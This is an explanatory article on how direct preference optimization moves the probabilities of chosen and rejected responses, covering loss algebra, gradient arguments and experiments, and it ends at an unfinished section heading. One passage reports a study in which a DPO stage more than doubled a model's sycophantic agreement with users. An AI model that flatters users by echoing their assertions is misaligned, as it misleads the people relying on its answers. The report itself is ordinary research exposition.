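# Does preference training teach language models mainly what to avoid rather than what to do?

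## What preference training is and what the question asks

In preference training, developers give a language model two responses to the same prompt, one labelled better than the other, and adjust the model to favour the better one. They use it for qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can describe, such as helpfulness or tone. It usually follows a stage in which the model learns to imitate examples. The most common way to train directly on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO). During DPO, the probability of the worse response often falls faster than the probability of the better one rises, and sometimes both fall. This has led to the suspicion that preference training teaches a model mainly what to avoid.

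### How a model assigns a probability to a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the part of the response already written, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, write the probability of the next token as $\pi(y^t \mid x, y^{<t})$, where $\pi$ is the model, $y^t$ is the $t$-th token of the response and $y^{<t}$ is the response tokens before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, a three-token answer with next-token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36.

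Over hundreds of tokens these products become tiny. If every token in a 200-token response has probability 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about 4 in 10²⁰. Researchers therefore add logarithms instead, which gives this response a log-probability of about −45. The model will almost never produce such a response word for word, even though each of its tokens is likely. Changing the probability of one particular text therefore matters mostly for its effect on the many similar texts around it.

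Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the imitation stage. Developers collect prompts with responses worth copying and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make each token of each example more probable. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues did this to OpenAI's GPT-3 with about 13,000 prompts and demonstrations from a team of about 40 contractors. SFT has only positive examples. It lowers the probability of other responses indirectly, because probabilities must sum to one.

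### Where the pairs come from

Preference pairs add the negative example. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. Nine ranked responses yield 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a different contractor would have reversed many of the labels.

By 2026 the judge was often another language model. For *Apertus 1.5*, the report on a fully open Swiss model family, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) generated responses with 24 models of widely different sizes and had a large Qwen model score each response for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The highest-scoring response to a prompt became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, which gave 245,898 pairs.

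This kind of data is off-policy, meaning that people or other models wrote the responses. On-policy data is sampled from the model being trained ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for whatever picks the actions). An on-policy pair compares two responses the model produced, while an off-policy pair may compare two that it would almost never write. In either case the labels only rank one response above the other, so both may be poor or both excellent.

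### The route through a reward model

To turn comparisons into something a computer can optimise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

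Here $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, so comparisons alone cannot show that a response is good in absolute terms. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point separately, so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average.

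Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two steps. Developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to give chosen responses higher scores than rejected ones, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. Then the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring responses and lowers that of low-scoring ones. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model.

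The whole procedure aims at

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy that developers usually take after SFT. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over those responses, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, training would push the model toward text on which the reward model's scores are no longer reliable. Contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

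### The DPO loss, with one pair worked through

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. For any reward, the best possible solution to the objective above has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal model $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probability for each response, scales it up or down according to the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

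$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss, a number for training to make small, that contains nothing except the probabilities of the two responses. For one pair it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big), \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

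where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\theta$ its parameters. $\Delta_w$ is how far the chosen response's log-probability has moved from its value under the reference model, and $\Delta_l$ is the same for the rejected response. Training minimises the average over all pairs. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, reduces the calculation to a few lines of code with four inputs: the log-probability of each response under each of the two models.

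Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence summary of an article. The chosen response has two sentences and the rejected one has six. Under the reference model, their log-probabilities are −40 and −90; the second is lower largely because it has more tokens. After some training, the figures are −39 and −94. The chosen response has gained 1 and the rejected one has lost 4, so the margin between them has grown by 5. The loss subtracts the reference figures, so the shorter response's higher starting log-probability does not affect it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is 0.5, $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.62, and the loss is $-\log 0.62$, or 0.47. Before training, when the model was identical to the reference, the loss was $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69.

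Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling the pairs from the reference model, but people often reuse public datasets. If the SFT model behind such a dataset is not available, Rafailov and colleagues make a substitute by fitting a model to the chosen responses. This imitation step raises the probability of those responses before DPO begins, so any account of what DPO itself promotes has to consider it.

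### Pairwise training in the recipes of 2025 and 2026

DPO is still common among openly documented models, but it is rarely the only training step after SFT. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, uses it after SFT and before reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes DPO as the alignment stage after instruction tuning.

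Other developers have moved to an online form of DPO, in which the current model writes the candidate responses and a judge ranks them during training. The French company Mistral, in *Ministral 3* (2026), ends both its instruction-following and reasoning recipes with online DPO, and found the result significantly better aligned with human preferences than either SFT or offline DPO. Mistral also automatically counts any response that loops endlessly as the loser, which directly teaches the model what to avoid. Xu and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model with online DPO alone, but the same method produced short, brittle responses in their 70-billion-parameter model until they ran a round of offline DPO first.

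Several recipes don't use DPO. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning against a reward model so that the reward acts on the model's own output rather than on a fixed dataset. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) likewise keeps RLHF as a separate late stage. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training only on prompts whose answers a program can check for correctness, so no preference model was needed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialist models with reinforcement learning and then distilling them into one, with no pairwise stage.

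Closed laboratories publish much less. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that crowd workers help through "preference selection" but does not name an algorithm. Findings about offline DPO therefore apply most directly to open models and only by analogy to the strongest commercial systems.

### Three questions in one

The question "Does preference training teach mainly what to avoid?" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same one.

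The question can be about probabilities, namely whether training made the two-sentence summary more probable or only made the six-sentence one less so. Anyone with access to the model can compute the answer, but the loss does not determine it. If the two log-probabilities in the worked example had fallen to −45 and −100, the margin would still have grown by 5 and the loss would still be 0.47. Yuan and colleagues show training runs on a summarisation dataset in which both responses became more probable, and others in which both became less so. A drop in the chosen response's probability while the loss improves is usually called likelihood displacement. Yuan and colleagues also point out that such a drop is not always a fault. If a human expert or a much stronger model wrote the chosen response, its probability should ideally rise, or at least hold. If both responses came from the model being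 trained, it is unclear what the ideal would be.

The question can also be about which half of the preference data produces the improvement. Xu and colleagues report that the preference stage raised the average score on their development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the contribution of the chosen responses from that of the rejected ones. To separate them, researchers have to train on one half alone or examine the parts of the update separately. In *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) split the DPO update into a positive term, which raises the probability of the chosen response, and a negative term, which lowers that of the rejected one. They measured whether each term moved the model towards the answers it would eventually give to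 questions from a different dataset.

The question can also be about behaviour. The model may now keep to a length limit when someone asks for a three-line poem, or it may only have become less likely to ramble about news articles. Only tests on new prompts can show which is true. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that their models sometimes followed instructions in languages that were very rare in the fine-tuning data, which looks like a general habit of following instructions. But their models had also gone through SFT, so the observation does not isolate the effect of preference training.

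Olmo 3 shows how the answers can differ. Its developers found that further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, hurt the reasoning version of their model. When they then used DPO, performance improved across a wide range of benchmarks. Lambert recounts that the chosen responses came from the same Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. On the question about data, then, further imitation of the strong model did not help, and the gain depended on the contrast with the weak one. This does not show that the rejected responses would have been enough alone. It also does not settle the question about probabilities, because benchmark scores can improve whether the chosen responses become more or less probable.

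Preference training can change how a model behaves on new prompts in ways the labels did not target. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model more than doubled its rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with whatever the user asserts) after a DPO stage whose pairs neither favoured nor discouraged such agreement. Pairs that contrasted a strong model's response with a weak model's raised the rate more than pairs graded by a GPT model did.

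## What the pairwise loss asks for and how its gradient treats each response

The DPO loss depends on the two responses only through the margin $M = \Delta_w - \Delta_l$, where $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses relative to the reference model. For a given margin, the loss is therefore the same whether the model has become more likely to produce the chosen response or only less likely to produce the rejected one.

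### A loss that fixes only the gap

Suppose that both responses have a log-probability of −100 under the reference model and that $\beta = 0.1$. Training could take them to several places:

| Outcome | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −90 | −110 | 20 | 0.127 |
| Both rise | −60 | −80 | 20 | 0.127 |
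| Both fall | −150 | −250 | 100 | 0.00005 |

The loss is far lower when the log-probabilities of both responses fall, to −150 for the chosen one and −250 for the rejected one, although most people would expect the chosen one to rise and only the rejected one to fall. The chosen response is then about 5 × 10²¹ times less probable than before. If it has 100 tokens, their typical probability has dropped from 0.37 to 0.22.

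The loss does not guarantee that the model learns to avoid the rejected response either. When the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rise to −60 and −80, the loss is the same as for −90 and −110, but the rejected response has become almost 500 million times more probable. Yuan and colleagues warn that this matters most in safety training, where the rejected response may be one the model should never give.

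When each pair has a single label, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so no finite margin minimises it. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyse the consequences in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, using a simplified setting in which no response appears in two pairs and the model has a separate parameter for every response. In this setting, the loss approaches its minimum whenever the probabilities of the rejected responses go to zero and those of the chosen responses stay above zero, even slightly. Nearly all the probability may therefore end up on text that appears in no pair. Changing $\beta$ affects how fast the loss approaches its minimum but doesn't prevent this outcome. They argue that real training is closer to this setting than it looks, since most pairs have only one or a few labels and models have far more parameters than there are pairs.

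A log-probability cannot rise above zero but can fall without limit, so only the rejected response can widen the margin indefinitely. This is the loss formula's best support for the idea that DPO teaches avoidance. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a map of the loss for a chosen response that starts at a probability of 0.4 and a rejected one that starts at 0.1. If the rejected response stays at 0.1, the chosen one can reach 0.9 at most, which with $\beta = 0.1$ lowers the loss only from 0.69 to 0.65. If the chosen response stays at 0.4 and the rejected one falls to one in ten billion, the loss drops to 0.12.

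The ceiling matters much less for long responses. One that starts at −100 has plenty of room to rise, and a margin of 50 already brings the loss below 0.01. Disagreement between judges also limits how large a margin the loss favors. If many people label the same pair and 73% of them prefer the first response, the loss is lowest at a margin of 10 and increases beyond it, though it still determines only the gap between the two responses.

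Reward models also train on a margin alone, so their loss doesn't determine the absolute level of the rewards. Rafailov and colleagues show that this is harmless for a reward model, because adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the best policy under the RLHF objective. In DPO the scores come from probabilities, which must sum to one, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that only one reward function in each family of equivalent ones meets this requirement. So if the data determined the difference in score between every two possible responses to a prompt, it would also determine every probability. But real data usually compares only two of the enormous number of possible responses, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that the loss does not directly constrain how the model redistributes probability over all the others.

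### The argument that avoidance comes faster

Even if the loss leaves the endpoint open, it could still push harder on one response than on the other along the way. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, argue that it does. They describe the state of training by two ratios,

$$x_1 = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

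so that $x_1 = 2$ means that the chosen response has doubled in probability since the start. In these terms the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{x_1^{\beta}}{x_1^{\beta} + x_2^{\beta}}$$

and its partial derivatives, which measure how steeply the loss changes as one ratio moves and the other stays put, are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_1} = -\frac{\beta s}{x_1}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_2} = \frac{\beta s}{x_2}, \qquad \text{with } s = \frac{1}{1 + (x_1/x_2)^{\beta}}.$$

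Dividing the size of the first by the size of the second leaves

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial x_1}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial x_2}\right| = \frac{x_2}{x_1}.$$

Suppose the chosen response has doubled in probability and the rejected one has halved. With $\beta = 0.1$, the derivative is −0.023 for the chosen response and 0.093 for the rejected one, four times as large in magnitude. Feng and colleagues reason that as training continues, $x_1$ rises above 1 and $x_2$ falls below 1, so $x_2/x_1$ approaches zero. They conclude that DPO lowers the probability of disliked responses faster than it raises that of preferred ones, and so teaches a model to avoid bad responses more readily than to produce good ones.

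They use this to explain complaints that DPO-trained models struggle to produce preferred responses, especially when the two responses in a pair are nearly identical, and that DPO works poorly after weak SFT. Their map of the gradient shows that its effect depends on where training starts, and weak SFT can leave a model in a bad starting position. The gradient mostly raises the probability of the chosen response when that response is very improbable and the rejected one very probable, but mostly lowers the probability of the rejected response when it is already improbable.

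Several other papers make a similar argument. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities instead of the ratios. They find that as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the derivative for that response grows to infinity while the derivative for the chosen response shrinks to zero. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, note that the gradient divides by each response's probability, and infer that improbable responses receive stronger updates. Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, use the same division to explain why the chosen response becomes less probable during training.

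### The same gradient in other units

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Training changes $x_1$ and $x_2$ only indirectly, by adjusting the model's parameters. A large derivative with respect to $x_2$ shows that a given change in $x_2$ would change the loss a lot, but it does not show that a training step will produce that change.

By the chain rule, one obtains the derivative with respect to the logarithm of a quantity by multiplying the ordinary derivative by that quantity:

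$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log x_1} = x_1 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_1} = -\beta s, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log x_2} = x_2 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_2} = +\beta s.$$

These are equal and opposite everywhere. In the example where one response is doubled and the other is halved, both have a size of 0.047, so the fourfold difference is gone.

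The infinite derivative also disappears when the derivative is taken with respect to $\log x_2$. If the rejected response becomes ten billion times less probable while the chosen one's probability stays the same, the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is about 91 million, but the derivative with respect to $\log x_2$ is 0.009. This is the same size as the chosen response's log derivative and smaller than the 0.05 that both had at the start.

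In the earlier summarisation example, the chosen two-sentence summary started at a log-probability of −40 and the rejected six-sentence one at −90. The loss's derivative with respect to raw probability is therefore $e^{50}$ times as large for the rejected summary as for the chosen one before training begins. If the judge had preferred the long summary, the chosen response would have had the larger derivative, by the same factor. For the same update, the two derivatives are equal in size at the start when taken with respect to the ratios of Feng and colleagues, and equal throughout training when taken with respect to log-probabilities.

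That update is the one in the original DPO paper. For one pair, training moves the parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The first gradient in the brackets is the positive term, the second is the negative term, and the same coefficient multiplies both. Houliston et al. and Xiao et al. write each term equivalently as $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$. For an improbable response, both the numerator and the denominator become very small.

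A simple example is a model that chooses from a fixed list of responses, each with its own adjustable score. It converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do for tokens. The derivative of a response's log-probability with respect to its own score is one minus its probability, so the derivative never exceeds 1, however improbable the response becomes.

In this model, a DPO step raises the chosen response's score by a small amount $c$ and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount. With starting probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the chosen log-probability rises by $0.7c$ and the rejected one falls by $1.3c$, because the probabilities must still sum to one. The rejected response therefore changes faster in proportion to its probability. But the chosen response's probability rises by $0.28c$ while the rejected one's falls by only $0.13c$, although the rejected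 response has the larger raw derivative. For long responses, whose probabilities are tiny, the proportional difference also nearly disappears.

The chain rule shows only that we can't use the quotient $x_2/x_1$ to determine whether DPO treats the two responses evenly in a real language model. It doesn't prove that DPO does, because log-probabilities are also a choice of units and the two terms can have very different effects on the parameters.

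Feng and colleagues offer no other evidence and leave experimental tests of their theory to future work. Their account also assumes that the chosen response's probability rises above its reference value, which does not happen in likelihood displacement. The quotient would still be below 1 as long as the margin is positive, but their description of training would have to change.

In a test, Yan and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on four prompts with ten possible responses. The chosen and rejected responses started at a probability of 0.12. The chosen responses first became more probable and later less so, while responses outside the dataset gained probability. Meanwhile, the derivative with respect to the rejected probability rose sharply, as they had predicted.

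But that derivative would increase sharply whenever a rejected response's probability approached zero, whatever happened to the chosen response's probability. If each response to each prompt in their experiment had had its own independent score, each DPO step would have raised the chosen response's score and lowered only its competitors' scores, so the chosen response's probability could not have fallen. The late decline more likely happened because the network used the same parameters for different prompts and responses.

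### What the gradient-imbalance study measured

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, extend the argument and add experiments. They call a loss balanced if its derivatives with respect to the chosen and rejected probabilities cancel on average. They classify DPO as negatively imbalanced, meaning that the rejected response has the larger derivative. This is true only when the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one. Longer responses usually have much lower probabilities, so the direction of the imbalance may depend almost entirely on which response is longer.

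Their own theory also includes a proof that a DPO step changes the scores of the chosen and rejected responses by the same amount in opposite directions, assuming that changing one response's score barely affects the scores of others. In their approximation, a balanced loss would instead scale each response's update by its probability, so improbable responses would get smaller updates. This difference between the two training methods is not evidence that DPO neglects the chosen response.

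The experiments compare DPO with several reweighted versions of it. On an artificial task with 20 prompts and 20 responses, DPO averaged a reward of 4.28, and the reweighted versions averaged between 3.79 and 5.40. The version with the highest reward was unstable when training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and scored slightly worse than DPO on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

Their main proposal, Balanced-DPO, did better on the Llama model. On SafeRLHF, it raised the helpfulness score from −0.69 to 0.78 and lowered the harm score from −1.94 to −4.13 (lower is better). On a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, helpfulness barely changed (1.38 to 1.45), while harm fell from −2.98 to −3.81. All of these scores came from models trained to judge such responses.

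Ma and colleagues don't report what happened to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so their results show that reweighting the two terms can improve a model's output, but not that DPO had been teaching avoidance. Some of the gain may also come from an adjustment for length, because Balanced-DPO gives more weight to the response with the higher log-probability, which is usually the shorter one. For example, log-probabilities of −40 and −90 give weights of 0.69 and 0.31.

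### The weight that fades for both responses

The coefficient in front of the two terms changes during training. Apart from the constant $\beta$, it is $\sigma(-\beta M)$, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as a measure of how wrongly the model orders the pair. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that this weight starts at one half for every pair and falls continuously as the margin $M$ grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.12 at a margin of 20, 0.007 at 50 and 0.00005 at 100.

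For pairs in the wrong order, the weight rises but can never exceed 1, as *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) notes. At a margin of −50 it is already 0.993. If the loss were built on the normal distribution instead of the logistic function, the weight would keep growing as the ordering got worse. DPO's bound limits how much a badly misordered pair, which may simply have the wrong label, can affect the update.

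Training can fail badly without this weight. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's without the weight. When they asked the resulting model to summarise Reddit posts, it produced long strings of the word "when". They attribute the failure to unconstrained minimisation of likelihood. A log-probability has no lower bound, so the push against the rejected response can continue indefinitely. In DPO, that push weakens as the weight shrinks.

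The sigmoid weight in DPO's gradient scales both terms equally, so it cannot itself bias training towards avoidance. However, it can leave the chosen response less likely than it was at the start, because once the rejected response has fallen far enough, the pair does almost nothing to raise the chosen one. In the example where the two responses end at log-probabilities of −150 and −250, the upward push on the chosen response is about 11,000 times weaker than at the start, even though that response has become vastly less probable. SFT would still train on the same response at full weight.

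The formula does guarantee one thing about each step. Yuan and colleagues show that a sufficiently small update on a single pair changes its margin by an amount proportional to

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\|^2,$$

which cannot be negative. The margin therefore grows, or at worst stays the same. Whether it grows because the chosen response rises or because the rejected one falls depends on the lengths of these two gradients and on how far they point the same way. Both are properties of the model and the pair, and one has to measure them. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often had the longer gradient, an asymmetry that does not depend on whether one counts in probabilities or in logarithms.

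## Why the chosen and rejected probabilities move together

In the earlier example of a model with a separate score for every response, a DPO step that raises the chosen score by $c$ and lowers the rejected score by $c$ increases the chosen log-probability by $c\,(1-p_w+p_l)$, where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. That amount can't be negative, so the chosen response never loses probability. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the result to datasets with many comparisons, where a response gains probability if it wins more often in the data than the current model predicts, so a response that always wins keeps gaining probability.

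A language model computes the probability of every text from the same parameters, so an update that makes the rejected response less likely also changes the probability of similar texts, often including the chosen response.

### What one training step does to each response

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. Each gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that log-probability fastest, and its length measures how steep the rise is. A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters by $C(g_w - g_l)$, where $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta$ times the weight that fades as the margin grows. For a small step, the change in a log-probability is the inner product of its gradient with this movement:

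$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is positive when raising one response also raises the other. Yuan and colleagues call this mutual dependence gradient entanglement, and they distinguish three outcomes:

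| Size of the inner product | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| Between them, with the rejected gradient longer | Falls | Falls more |
| Between them, with the chosen gradient longer | Rises more | Rises |

For example, suppose the squared lengths are 1 for the chosen gradient and 4 for the rejected one, and the cosine is 0.6. The inner product is then 1 × 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. In units of $C$, the two halves of the update have these effects:

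| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Positive term | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| Negative term | −1.2 | −4.0 |
| Total | −0.2 | −2.8 |

The margin grows by 2.6, so the loss falls, but the chosen response has become less likely. The negative term lowers its probability slightly more than the positive term raises it.

If the judge had preferred the other response, the same two gradients would give +2.8 for the chosen response and +0.2 for the rejected one. Entanglement therefore explains why the two probabilities move together, but it doesn't by itself favour avoidance. Both probabilities fall only if the cosine exceeds the ratio of the chosen gradient's length to the rejected gradient's length, which is 0.5 in this example. Because a cosine can't exceed 1, the rejected gradient must be longer for this to happen. If the gradients had equal lengths, the chosen response's probability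 could never fall in a small step, however similar the two responses were.

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes the direction of the changes to the similarity of the gradients, and the size of the changes to the initial probabilities. The direction also depends on the lengths of the gradients. The explanation of size is right for raw probabilities, which change by roughly the probability times the change in its logarithm. If the chosen response in the example had a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.01, and $C$ were 0.1, the chosen response's probability would fall by 0.008 and the rejected one's by only 0.0028.

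These small changes can add up to a large drop over many steps. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports such a drop in GPT-2 Medium, trained on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset. Between the first and the thousandth pass through the data, the average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for chosen responses and from −259 to −437 for rejected ones.

### Which tokens tie the responses together

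The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its gradient is also a sum over tokens. The inner product of the chosen and rejected responses' gradients therefore has one term for every pair of a chosen token and a rejected token. Some of these terms are negative and help DPO separate the responses, while others are positive and make the two responses' probabilities move in the same direction.

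Yuan and colleagues begin with single-token responses in a simplified model where training changes only the last layer. The rest of the network turns the prompt into a fixed vector $h$, the hidden state. If the model initially spreads its probability evenly over $M$ tokens, the inner product of the chosen and rejected tokens' gradients is $-\|h\|^2/M$, and each gradient's squared length is $\|h\|^2(M-1)/M$. With ten tokens, these are −0.1 and 0.9 times $\|h\|^2$. The gradients partly oppose each other because the two tokens compete for the same position. A training step raises the chosen token's log-probability by one unit and lowers the rejected token's by one unit.

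The same is true at the last position of two longer responses that differ only in their last token. But the update to that token also changes parameters that the model uses to predict the earlier tokens. Those tokens are identical in both responses, so any change in their probability affects both equally. If there are many of them, their combined change can outweigh the change at the end.

The most troublesome case is when the responses differ in the middle. Yuan and colleagues analyse two responses that are identical except for one word, using a simplified model with adjustable token scores at each position. They find that the probabilities of the tokens before that word barely change, the chosen word gains probability while the rejected word loses it, and the shared tokens that follow lose probability in both responses. This last result assumes, following earlier work, that the model gives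 the shared tokens a higher probability after the chosen word than after the rejected one.

Suppose the next shared token has a probability of 0.9 after the chosen word and 0.6 after the rejected word. Each term in the training objective changes the token's score by one minus its probability, so less likely tokens get a larger push. The positive term raises the score by 0.1 and the negative term lowers it by 0.4, a net change of −0.3. If there is only one alternative token, its score rises by 0.3. The shared token's log-probability then falls by 0.06 after the chosen word and by 0.24 after the rejected word. If the chosen and rejected words started out equally likely, the chosen word's log-probability rises by about 1 in the same units, so about 17 such shared tokens would cancel the gain.

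The direction of the net push on the shared tokens' scores depends on the assumption. If those tokens were more probable after the rejected word, the net push would be upward in both responses.

### The sentiment experiment

To test these predictions, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The prompt was a short statement such as "1 week to my Birthday!" The chosen response gave the correct label, and the rejected response was the same text with the opposite label. They wrote the responses in four formats:

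| Format | Chosen response for a positive tweet |
|---|---|
| Single token | Positive. |
| Short suffix | Positive sentiment. |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement. |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement. |

The chosen log-probability rose only in the single-token format. It fell with the short suffix and fell further with the long one, as the token-level analysis predicts. The cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients soon became negative for single tokens and stayed negative, but it was positive with a suffix and larger for the longer one. In an example with both a prefix and a suffix, the gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those of some identical tokens were almost parallel.

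In the suffix formats, the probability of the chosen response fell even though the inner product never became large enough for the formula to predict a fall. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation is too loose. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that shared tokens make the two probabilities move together than it is for the exact condition under which the chosen probability falls. It is also an extreme case, since few real pairs differ by only one word.

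But ordinary pairs do share a lot of vocabulary. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, counted tokens in HH-RLHF and found that 69 token types, mostly function words, punctuation and formatting, made up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the overlap within pairs. When they left frequent tokens out of the response scores, the average cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients was lower at every DPO checkpoint they measured. The frequent tokens carried little information about which response was better. A reward model given only those tokens matched the human labels 51.7% of the time, compared with 61.4% for one given only the others. Saini and colleagues don't claim that masking removes entanglement in general, and a lower cosine alone does not show that the chosen response's probability stops falling.

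A frequent word can still matter, and a rare one can be correct in both responses. A wrong solution to a maths problem may contain several valid steps, and DPO penalises them along with the mistake. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes the inner product between each rejected token's gradient and the gradient of the chosen response, and penalises the token less if the two are aligned. It also compares each token's gradient with the average gradient of all chosen responses in the dataset. On an Olmo 3 model, the method scored an average of 0.97 points higher than DPO across 11 benchmarks. The gain is modest, but it suggests that some of what DPO suppresses in rejected responses is worth keeping.

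### An explanation based on embeddings

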